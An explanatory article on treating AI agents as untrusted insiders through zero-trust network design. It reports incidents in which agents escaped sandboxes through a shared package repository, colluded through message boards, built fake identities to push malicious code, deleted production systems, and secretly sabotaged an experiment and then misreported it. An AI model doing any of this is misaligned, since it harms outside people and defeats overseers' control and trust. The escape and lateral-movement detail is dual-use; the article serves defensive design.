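# Treating AI agents as untrusted insiders in network architecture

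## Corporate networks, lateral movement and zero trust

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, credentials and a task, so that it can act on other systems as well as write text. Companies now give agents accounts on their own networks, where an agent may read mail, query databases or change code. An agent that goes wrong there is already behind the defences meant to keep outsiders out. It may go wrong because an outsider steered it through instructions hidden in a document, because it pursued its task by means its operator would forbid, or because it made a mistake. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

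Treating agents as untrusted insiders means designing the network so that being inside it gives an agent no additional trust or access. Engineers originally developed this approach, mostly under the name zero trust, to defend against human intruders and dishonest employees, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

### Machines, credentials and traffic

A host is a single computer on a network, physical or virtual, with its own address. A workload is a program or group of programs that does a job on one or more hosts, such as a payroll system. Many companies package their workloads in containers. A container holds a program and the libraries it needs, and gives the program its own view of files and processes. Containers on the same host share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container. A virtual machine has its own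 kernel and isolates programs more strongly. A cluster is a pool of hosts managed by one control program. For example, an engineer can request five copies of a container, and the control program chooses which hosts run them. An attacker who takes over the control program therefore controls every host in the cluster.

A credential is whatever a person or program presents to prove its identity, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a certificate. After a successful login, a service usually issues a token, a string of characters that the person or program can present for some time instead of logging in again. Many tokens work for anyone who holds them, so a thief who copies one doesn't need the password.

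Engineers call traffic between a company's network and the internet north-south traffic, and traffic between machines inside the network east-west traffic. The traditional firewall, a device that allows or blocks connections according to rules, sits at the edge of the network, so it doesn't handle the connection when one internal machine queries a database two racks away.

An invented company makes the quantities easier to follow. It has 200 machines in 20 departments of ten. One of the machines is a package mirror, an internal server with copies of the software libraries that programmers would otherwise download from the internet, and all the machines use it. In the accounts department an AI agent handles invoices. It reads them from the mail server, compares them with the orders in one database, and opens a ticket in the ticket system when the figures disagree. Now and then it fetches a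 library from the mirror. Those four servers, all among the 200, are the only machines the invoice agent needs. (The link to its language model is separate and does not count among the four.)

The company's network is flat, meaning any machine can open a connection to any other. The invoice agent's machine can reach 199 others, but the agent needs only four of them. In total, the network permits 200 × 199 = 39,800 connections, counting each direction separately.

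### How one foothold becomes many

Intruders rarely start on the machine that holds what they want, so they spread from the first machine to others, which security staff call lateral movement, or pivoting. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sorts intruders' techniques by purpose, following the public ATT&CK catalogue of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The catalogue lists discovery, credential access, lateral movement and privilege escalation separately, but in practice intruders cycle through them.

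Suppose an intruder controls the invoice agent's machine with the rights of an ordinary user. They first find out which network addresses respond and what each machine runs, often with tools that came with the operating system. Next they search files and memory for passwords, keys and tokens, and find the password of a technician who once repaired the machine. They try it on the other 199 machines and log in wherever it works. On one of those machines the technician has administrator rights, which let the intruder read what other users' programs hold in memory and collect more credentials. The intruder then repeats the search with greater access.

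If every captured machine yielded credentials for two new ones, the total number captured would grow from 1 to 3, 7 and 15, and the seventh round would take in the whole company. Real intrusions spread less evenly, since one administrator's password may open everything at once. MITRE also lists attacks that spread through the tools administrators use to install software on many machines, and through shared places such as internal code repositories, where other users may open a tampered file. The package mirror in the example is one such shared place. MITRE also describes the use of stolen session cookies, which get past some second-factor checks because the real user has already completed them.

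An intruder moving through a network usually logs in with valid credentials, which CISA notes makes them harder to detect. On a flat network, the intruder can also try every stolen credential against every machine with little effort, limited only by each machine's own login and the security of its software. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the reference text published by the US standards agency NIST as SP 800-207, lists unauthorised lateral movement among the biggest challenges for federal agencies and attributes it to the practice of giving people broad access to internal resources once they have logged in.

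### Where zero trust came from

People had objected to relying on network location long before then. Rose and colleagues cite a US defence programme called "black core", which moved protection from the perimeter to individual transactions, and the Jericho Forum, a group that publicised the objection in 2004. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, coined the term "zero trust".

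*No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) takes its title from an old industry saying that a network should be like an M&M, hard outside and soft inside. Its main example against this design is Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a firm that supplied software to credit bureaus. A defence that sorts traffic into inside and outside does little to stop someone like Cummings, whose job gave him access to clients' passwords. He agreed to sell credit reports to a crime ring for $60 each and set up a laptop to download them automatically. The thefts continued until 2002, two years after he had left the job, and were noticed by Ford Motor Credit, a customer of the bureaus. They covered about 30,000 identities and cost at least $2.7 million.

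Kindervag proposed dropping the idea of a trusted network. He argued that companies should secure access to every resource wherever the request comes from, give each user the least privilege the job requires, and inspect and log all traffic, including internal traffic. He also warned against treating data packets as if they were people, because the information in a packet about who sent it may be false.

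Two months later, *Build Security Into Your Network's DNA* (Kindervag, 2010) argued that networks were flat because engineers started at the internet connection, built inwards, and finally let users plug in whatever they liked. Kindervag proposed attaching every zone of the network to a central "segmentation gateway", so that traffic between zones would have to pass inspection. He compared virtual LANs, the usual way of dividing a network in software, to the yellow line on a road, which a driver can cross. His design was theoretical, and he admitted that some of its components did not yet exist.

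Google began to rethink employee access after Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009, according to BeyondCorp's *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) describes how the company assumed that its internal network was as dangerous as the public internet and began moving its corporate applications onto the internet, behind a proxy that checks each request. Employees' computers in Google's own buildings join an "unprivileged" network, which connects to the internet and a few basic services. An engineer in the office therefore goes through the same checks as one in a coffee shop.

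Kindervag put the barrier between network zones, while Google put it in front of each application. Where the barrier sits affects lateral movement. Rose and colleagues point out that a company relying on identity checks over an open network still lets an intruder explore it and launch denial-of-service attacks from within. They say a full design combines identity, segmentation and control of the network infrastructure.

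Their definition of zero trust rests on seven tenets, here in shortened form:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. All communication needs the same protection, and a place on the company's network earns no trust.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the least privilege the task needs. Permission for one resource does not carry over to another.
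4. A changeable policy settles each request. It draws on the identity of the requester, the application and the state of the requesting machine, and may add behaviour and circumstances such as the time of day.
5. The company monitors the condition of its machines and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Authentication and authorisation come before access, and the company can repeat them during a session.
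7. The company collects what it can about machines, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve the policy.

The third tenet is the most effective against the loop described above, because it stops the intruder from moving from one machine to the next. It also requires the most labour, since somebody has to know which requester needs which resource. Rose and colleagues call the tenets an ideal and expect most organisations to run a mixture of old and new approaches. That is still a fair description. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit office, found that 17 of 22 federal agencies had not fully addressed the official guidance in their zero-trust plans.

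### One request, from laptop to database

The design has two main components. A policy decision point determines whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point in the request's path opens or closes the connection accordingly. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which puts it into effect.

In NIST's example, an employee tries to open the human resources database from a laptop. A small program on the laptop, which NIST calls a "device agent" (it has nothing to do with AI), intercepts the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine checks the request against its records of users and machines, the database's own requirements and current threat reports, then logs its decision. If the engine approves the request, the policy administrator sends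 the laptop and a gateway in front of the database what they need to connect, such as an address, a port and a session key. These instructions travel on a control channel, separate from the data. The laptop and gateway then open an encrypted connection, which the policy administrator closes when the work is done, time runs out or a security alert arrives.

The engine's checks vary by company. Ward and Beyer describe Google's rule for a code review tool. The user must belong to the engineering group and have a sufficient trust level. The device must be managed by Google, be in good standing, and have a sufficient trust level. The proxy checks these conditions on every request and refuses access if any of them fails, so a laptop that fell out of good standing would be refused at its next request.

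There is no further control past the enforcement point. Rose and colleagues compare the space behind it to an airport, where security staff screen passengers once and everyone in the departure area is then considered safe. NIST calls this space an implicit trust zone and wants it made as small as possible by moving the enforcement point close to the resource. If the example company placed one gateway in front of each department, an intruder who got through could still reach the ten machines behind it.

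### What an agent is made of

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) presents this history as a steady movement of the trust decision towards the action it governs. In this account, the decision moved from the network's edge to Google's proxy, and then with NIST across the whole enterprise. Tallam proposes moving it next to each step an agent takes. NIST's SP 800-207 can already apply to agents, since its "subjects" include applications and other non-human requesters. NIST's 2026 concept paper on the identity of AI agents cited SP 800-207 among the existing guidance, ExecutiveGov reported. But an agent has several parts, and they interact with the network in different ways.

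The language model produces text and opens no connections to the company's systems. Some of that text consists of requests to use tools. A surrounding program carries out these requests and returns the results to the model, repeating this until the task is finished. Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) calls this program the harness and distinguishes it from the environment, which is the files, databases and other systems the agent acts on. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) calls much the same thing "scaffolding". Even within Anthropic, usage varies. *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses "harness" for the instructions and guardrails under which the model works, while *Scaling Managed Agents* uses it for the loop that calls the model and routes its tool requests, which is the useful sense for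 networks.

When an agent processes an invoice for an accountant, the harness gives the model the text of the supplier's email. The model outputs a request to look up order 4417, and the harness runs the query under the agent's database account. The invoice and order amounts differ, so the model outputs a request for a ticket and the harness opens one. The database receives only a query from an authorised account, so it cannot distinguish a query that came from the accountant's instructions from one that came from a sentence a stranger planted in the email.

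Many agents also write and run code in a sandbox, a confined environment such as a container or virtual machine. Credentials kept inside the sandbox can be exposed to that code. Anthropic at first ran the harness, session log and sandbox of its hosted agents in a single container, so code written by the model ran alongside the agent's tokens. An attacker who persuaded the model to read its own environment could use the tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered issuing more limited tokens, but that would have meant relying on assumptions about what increasingly capable models could not do with them. It instead moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. Tokens for outside services are now stored in a vault, and a proxy fetches them and makes calls on the agent's behalf. This removes the credential-gathering step of the loop, at least inside the sandbox, but the agent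 can still make any call that the proxy allows.

Many agents have no such arrangement. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual case at supercomputing centres, where an agent started under a user's login inherits that user's authority over files, tools and network connections. The invoice agent is somewhat better off because it has its own accounts for the mail server, the database and the ticket system. But its harness and sandbox share one machine in the accounts department, and on a flat network any code running in the sandbox can try to connect to the other 195 machines as easily as to the four it needs.

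## What it means to treat an agent as an untrusted insider

An insider is any person or program with authorised access to a system. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing; the invoice agent is an insider because the company gave it its own accounts. "Untrusted" means that neither the agent's position on the network nor its record is enough to get a request approved. When the agent looks up order 4417, the database responds because a policy allows this account to read orders for this job. The agent's thousands of earlier harmless lookups don't count in its favour. A bad record can still count against it, because NIST's fourth tenet allows a policy to consider behaviour, so the agent may lose its access after a burst of odd requests.

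An untrusted insider is an actor with legitimate access whose requests the network never grants merely because of the actor's location or past behavior. Philip Cummings, the help-desk worker in Kindervag's example, was a trusted insider.

Security teams already have routines for malware, untrusted code and employees, but none of them fits an agent well. Malware does no useful work, so teams find it, remove it and block whatever it connects to. Doing that to the invoice agent would stop invoice processing. Untrusted code, such as the script on a web page, may do useful work, but it can do that work in a sandbox with nothing valuable inside. The invoice agent has to reach the order database to compare an invoice with an order, and a sandbox around its code doesn't restrict the queries it sends there. Employees are the closest fit, because they are also given access they could misuse. But employers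 rely on a lot besides technical limits, including references, the threat of dismissal and the slow pace at which one person works.

### Compromised, misaligned and mistaken agents

An agent can do damage from the inside in at least three ways. A compromised agent follows an outsider's instructions, which may be hidden in an invoice, for example. A misaligned agent chooses on its own to pursue its task, or some other goal, by means its operator would forbid, as OpenAI's agents did when they entered Hugging Face's systems. A mistaken agent uses its access for its assigned job but does the job wrong. These problems need different remedies, because filtering out planted instructions doesn't help when an agent causes harm without them, and a well-trained agent can still delete the wrong table.

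*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" more narrowly, for misalignment that arises in training and appears only after deployment. It compares such an agent to an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the company's goals. The wider sense is more useful for network design because the order database receives the same kind of query from the same account in all three cases.

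An apparent error took down a customer-facing system at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes, and that it chose to delete and recreate the environment, The Decoder reports. Amazon disputes parts of this. According to TechTarget, the company acknowledged a single outage, in a tool for tracking cloud costs in one of its 39 regions, and blamed user error. Amazon was referring to misconfigured access controls that had given the engineers broader permissions than expected, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The same report notes that Kiro's changes did not require the approval from a colleague that a human engineer would typically have needed for a production change.

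On either account, Kiro used permissions it already had rather than breaking in. Those permissions may have been wider than anyone intended, but AWS's systems could not distinguish intended permissions from accidental ones. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports a smaller loss, which occurred while Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

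### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do in cyberattacks by asking agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some agents in one such exercise targeted real people and organisations instead. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen came from Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

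In the worst run, the agent submitted a malicious code change to a public project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the person who raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas. He warned the maintainer that the change would install malware, and the agent used another fake account to discredit him. The maintainer refused the change. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases harm had been avoided only narrowly, through human vigilance.

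The agents ran inside virtual machines, and none tried to break out or attack the institute's own systems. They didn't need to, because UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and had not told the agents to avoid real targets. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the result "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. That is a fair criticism of the test, but the internet access also makes this a case about insiders, because the damage would have travelled over a connection that the operator had granted. The configuration doesn't explain all of the misbehaviour. In a number of runs a faulty prompt wrongly suggested that the task had no solution within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

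The attack could have come from misalignment or from a mistake, since Mythos 5's reasoning had repeatedly described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If it was a mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the run. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary to save space. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A second program without internet access made up the responses to the model's actions, so the replay could not harm anyone.

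With about four such factual corrections, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when the researchers asked it directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 corrections in place, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A simple mistake does not easily explain this. Järviniemi and colleagues call it "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model tends towards conclusions that let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. Six of the seven models in the replay attacked even though, when asked, they answered that attacking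 would cause harm. The exception was Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5.

The replay has three weaknesses. It put prohibitions in a summary, but operators usually put them in the agent's main instructions, where they may work better. It was also a simulation, so a model that described its surroundings as simulated was right, even if its reasons were bad. Finally, the researchers could not examine how Anthropic trained the model, so their training-based explanation remains a hypothesis.

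### Anthropic's 2025 study and what followed

Researchers had looked for this kind of behaviour in simulations a year earlier. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study of June 2025 gave models from several developers access to a fictional company's email, a harmless business goal, and a reason to act against the company, such as a plan to replace them. Some models blackmailed an employee to avoid being shut down. Other scenarios tested for corporate espionage and actions that would lead to a person's death. The scenarios gave the models few harmless options, so the results show what models could do under pressure but don't estimate how often deployed agents would do it.

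*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the original blackmail tests, notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests, but it also describes new failures. In one scenario, an agent working on a fictional research project at an AI company has objected to an experiment, and the project lead overrules it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found that the training program would load any file with the right name from a local folder, and put a file of zeros there. The experiment ran for three hours and changed nothing, but the agent reported that the experiment had completed successfully. It admitted the substitution only when the project lead asked directly about local changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. The other eleven models interfered secretly once in a combined 220 runs, though most sometimes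 blocked or altered the experiment openly.

Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenario against particular models, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they did not find the conditions under which it fails. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini's output also mentioned that the scenario might be a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four frontier models working as coding assistants. Lynch and colleagues also point to a case outside the laboratory, involving an agent built on OpenClaw, a program that gives models broad permissions for personal use. After a maintainer of the charting library matplotlib rejected its code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

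### The argument and its premises

The case for treating agents as untrusted insiders runs as follows.

1. Agents hold real access.
2. Nobody can verify an agent's future conduct from its instructions or its past behaviour.
3. Network limits work whatever the agent's reasons.
4. So the limits on an agent should not depend on its good conduct.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) likewise concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

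The first premise is a matter of degree, and the argument gets stronger as an agent's permissions grow. A chatbot that answers questions from public documents has almost no permissions worth limiting. Kiro could delete a production environment, and the agents at supercomputing centres inherit all of their users' permissions.

The evidence on instructions for the second premise comes from the replay, where an explicit ban worked most of the time. An operator would welcome that result, but would not accept a firewall that let through 3 forbidden connections in 25. Questioning the agent beforehand adds little, because the models' answers in the replay differed widely from what they did.

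An agent's past behaviour is useful evidence, but it carries over badly from one setting to another. Lynch and colleagues found that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 never tampered with the records in 20 runs of a scenario where a company founder wanted to hide a payment to himself. In a research scenario, the same model interfered without permission in 11 of 20 runs, though it told the team. They also had it grade whether another model had obeyed its operator. When told that the true grade would help train future models not to refuse, Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong grade in 82% of calls. Even within one setting, 20 clean runs are few. By the Wilson confidence interval, which the researchers use, 0 failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

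A record also covers only one version of a model, while the agent's account usually stays in use after that version is replaced. Before the incident, Anthropic's own behaviour tests had rated Mythos 5 roughly comparable to its Opus 4.8. UK AISI later built 100 simulated cyber challenges, and Järviniemi and colleagues report that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%. Opus 4.8 often ran out of working memory, so its rate might have been higher in longer runs. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose with each release, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests from before the model's public release, in which GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than both earlier models. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses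 to its actions were fabricated, so its rate in a real network could be different.

Newer Anthropic models did far better on the same challenges. Mythos 5.1 reached the last stage in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. They also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from that. If the 0.3% rate held in ordinary work, a company running 1,000 tasks a day would see about three such attempts daily. It probably wouldn't hold, since the challenges put the models under unusual pressure, but nobody has measured the rate in ordinary work.

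The *Systematic Survey* goes further, concluding that no test before deployment can detect an agentic insider threat. That is true only because the survey defines such threats as agents that behave well in tests. Mythos 5 did misbehave in a test, and the difference between 60% and zero is useful to anyone choosing a model. The second premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Tests can show which agent is probably safer, but they can't show that an agent is safe with access it doesn't need.

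The third premise has some direct support. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in the simulated challenges, the main reason given in its reasoning was a practical obstacle. In one run, it recorded that the network blocked the port for sending email and that a captcha had stopped it from opening a GitHub account. GPT-5.5's clean record was also due more to such barriers than to any objection in its reasoning. A blocked port has the same effect whether an agent is compromised, misaligned or mistaken.

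But a limit works only if it is actually in place and covers every route. In the real incident, the agent got around some network restrictions on GitHub by using Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. In separate incidents at Anthropic, testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

Network limits also don't prevent harm that an agent can do through permitted connections. Gemini's file of zeros went into a folder the agent could already write to, and Kiro deleted an environment it had permission to change. If the example company confined the invoice agent to its four servers, a bad run could no longer reach the other 195 machines, but it could still open a thousand false tickets. Permissions inside each system the agent can reach should therefore not depend on its good conduct either.

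### Objections

Amazon made the most practical objection in its reply to the Kiro reports, arguing that agents only inherit existing access problems. An engineer with the same excess permissions could have deleted the same environment. UK AISI partly agrees, and says that standard security practice remains the most effective response. But many access rules work tolerably only because of how people behave. Engineers at AWS typically had a second person check a production change, and nobody had extended that rule to the agent. An employee's unused permission may cause no harm for years because the employee never thinks to try it. UK AISI observed that agents explore routes their operators did not intend, and often search a test environment to find out what they can reach. An agent is therefore more likely than an employee to run into existing access problems.

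Another objection is that companies control human insiders partly through punishment and dismissal, which do not deter software. This is correct, and it counts against treating an agent as an employee. But it is no reason to loosen the technical limits, which have to replace deterrence. Deterrence still applies to the people who deploy the agent and to the company that sells it. Unlike employers, operators can also stop every copy of an agent at once. UK AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alert, but by then the unsanctioned activity had been going on for three days.

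A more serious difficulty is that many copies can fail together, which suggests that "insider" is too mild a word. Two dishonest employees have to find each other before they can conspire, but copies of one model share its flaws and may respond to the same obstacle in the same way. In UK AISI's test, one agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate with other agents on the challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used those accounts. Engineers can miss this risk if they set limits one agent at a time. Suppose each of the example company's 20 departments had an agent with access to four servers, three that no other agent used and the shared package mirror. Each agent could reach 4 machines, but together they could reach 61 of the 200. A company that deploys many copies therefore has to work out their combined blast radius and closely check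 any place where one copy can leave something for another. Buying from several developers helps less than it might seem to, because six of the eight models in the simulated challenges, from two companies, tried to deliver malicious code at least sometimes.

Finally, tight limits may remove the usefulness that justified the agent. This is a small worry for the invoice agent, because somebody can list the four servers it needs. It is a much bigger one for an agent that does research or writes software, because the operator often can't list the necessary connections in advance and the agent may do its best work by finding a source nobody thought of. UK AISI faced this choice in its tests and gave its agents internet access, because they needed tools and because it wanted to see what a capable human attacker could do. It admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as the models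 improved. The institute is building finer network controls into these tests, which it hopes will keep them realistic, and its staff must now justify internet access each time.

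## How OpenAI's agents moved through two companies' networks in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The agents had started in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. They could reach an internal package repository, which served the same purpose as the example company's package mirror, and they used it to leave messages for each other and to get out of the sandboxes. Six days after the intrusion ended, agents also gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

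OpenAI has published a technical report with a table of events, and Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives the victim's side. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' messages and reasoning. The accounts match on the main steps but differ on some times and on the agents' goals. Times are in UTC.

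### The test environment

OpenAI gave each agent its own container with a command line, Python, a browser and the ability to install packages, and controlled network access separately. The containers were not supposed to contact public package sites. Instead, they fetched software from Artifactory, JFrog's package repository software, which OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory was connected to the internet so that it could download the packages it mirrored. Some workloads could also read web pages through a second service, WebCache, which applied OpenAI's central rules.

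This design was meant to keep agents away from the internet and from each other, but the separation between agents was weak from the start. Many workloads used the same Artifactory with the same credential, so logins did not distinguish one agent from another, and one agent could read what another had left there.

### The repository becomes a message board

The first known misuse came on 20 April, when an agent wrote a file to Artifactory. On 8 May, during a training run, another agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive links it could not open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch the links. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file in the repository.

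Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file wrote a note in Artifactory asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes from 13 May onwards and added their own. They did not need to exploit a flaw, because the shared credential let them write files as well as fetch them.

The block on internet access failed on 26 May. Agents used information from the message board to find a flaw that let them send requests to outside addresses through Artifactory. The containers still had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents now had a transitive path, which is a route to a forbidden destination through a permitted service.

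On the same day, other agents misused WebCache. They found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, used them to create a repository on Hugging Face, and set up a small proxy there that fetched other pages. OpenAI had given these workloads web access on purpose, but WebCache also let through requests that made changes to other people's sites. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode was connected to the July intrusion.

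An internal team at OpenAI noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access around this time, but training continued. On 11 June the company began training a new, unusually persistent model with access to the same Artifactory, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a reconstruction from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The new model could read messages that earlier models had left.

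### The June alert and the July rebuild

OpenAI was also running ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI switched off some safeguards for these tests to measure the models' maximum capabilities. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests. Some of those may be impossible, because not every vulnerability allows an attack. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

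On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run became administrators of Artifactory. They started from the shared credential and used a flaw in an old part of the login system, which accepted a forged token and returned a valid one with administrator rights. They then created accounts and later ran their own code inside the service. Every other workload that used this Artifactory now depended on a repository the agents controlled.

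The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network addresses and ports to see what responds. The responders traced it to ExploitGym and correctly worked out that agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but a port sweep may have looked normal in a test where agents are told to attack software.

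The run overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on 4 July. During the recovery on 5 July, responders found the agents' accounts and code, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By then, agents had held administrator access for almost nine days. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although its on-call staff had identified the board on 27 June.

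OpenAI brought a rebuilt Artifactory online early on 6 July. The company removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable login paths and restricted the kinds of requests agents could send. These changes worked at first, and Artifactory refused three attempts to reach outside addresses that afternoon. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached a public bug-tracking page on the internet.

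The rebuild had fixed the flaws that responders knew about, but untrusted agents still shared a complex service that was connected to the internet. Another unknown flaw in Artifactory was therefore enough to let them out again.

### The second escape

The message board also came back on 8 July. Agents could no longer leave files under the shared credential, so they wrote messages as directory names in Artifactory's cache. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that this required only the permissions an agent needs to install packages. Artifactory was not designed to hide one user's activity from another. More than 50 agents found the new board within a few hours.

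On 9 July, two agents separately gained root access (full control) in the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt even though the sandbox had failed, but the agent went through Artifactory instead.

The agents' internet access was limited at first. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a study of the public traces by Alex Forman and colleagues, found that agents could apparently load web addresses but not submit forms or send data. They got around this by using public services that act when someone opens a link, such as a website that takes screenshots of other pages. The agents created almost a million shortened links to carry pieces of code. Restricting agents to read requests gives little protection if an outside service will turn those requests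 into actions.

The agents also took full control of a container outside OpenAI. It belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, and ran a program the customer had put on the internet for testing attack code against CyberGym, a related benchmark. OpenAI dates the agents' first root access to 11:34 on 9 July, while Hugging Face's timeline shows commands running as root from 04:01. Modal says its platform and the isolation between customers held, so the agents controlled nothing else there. But the container had an ordinary internet connection, and the agents launched the rest of the campaign from it.

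Meanwhile, agents attacked other users of Artifactory. They replaced a trusted container image (the template from which a container starts) in Artifactory's cache with one of their own. Any workload that requested the trusted image could have received and run the agents' image instead, but OpenAI found no evidence that any workload did.

### From a dataset worker to several clusters

The launchpad had no direct network path to Hugging Face's internal machines, according to the company's summary, reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents entered through datasets, which the public can upload and which worker programs in Hugging Face's production systems open. On 10 July an agent found 14 users' tokens in a public dataset, checked that the tokens allowed uploads, and posted them on the message board.

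Hugging Face's allowlist restricted the web addresses from which its workers could load data, but it did not check references to files on a worker's own disk, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026). At 04:38 on 11 July, a worker opened a dataset that an agent had prepared, and the worker returned its own settings, including production credentials. Those credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later.

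At 16:07 an agent ran its first command on a worker, using a second flaw in the way workers read a dataset's settings. Agents eventually ran code on 41 workers and controlled them through a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. Each compromised worker checked the dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results there. When Hugging Face's network blocked direct outbound traffic, the agents relayed it through a public proxy hosted on the platform, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents had also used a transitive path to get out of the first company's network.

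The workers ran in clusters managed by Kubernetes, a common control program for containers. Each host in such a cluster gets its own credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service. Hugging Face had not blocked containers from querying that service, so code in a container could collect the host's credentials. One agent running GPT-5.6 Sol did this, and the credentials let it read information about that host and the worker on it. It then asked for wider listings of the cluster and for the cluster's stored secrets, but Kubernetes denied both requests.

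Those refusals limited what an agent could do with one stolen credential, which is the purpose of least privilege. But agents also used host credentials to request new tokens for service accounts, the identities under which programs run in Kubernetes, and noze reports that these requests succeeded. An agent running the internal research model entered a more privileged program on one host and gained root access to that host. According to noze, the agents then built a self-restarting fleet across eleven hosts.

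From there they collected credentials in bulk. Tailscale, the company that makes Hugging Face's VPN, counts 136 keys in one production secret store that the agents read. Late on 11 July an agent took the credential of a connector, a tool for managing access to the clusters. Because of a setup mistake, the connector's account belonged to a group with full administrator rights, and several internal clusters accepted the same credential. The agent used it to list about 54 destinations. If each cluster had required its own credential, stealing one would have opened only one cluster. Hugging Face has since switched to separate credentials for each cluster.

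OpenAI describes the result more narrowly, as administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a privileged container in another with access to its host's files. It says the agents went from running code in a single worker to having administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours.

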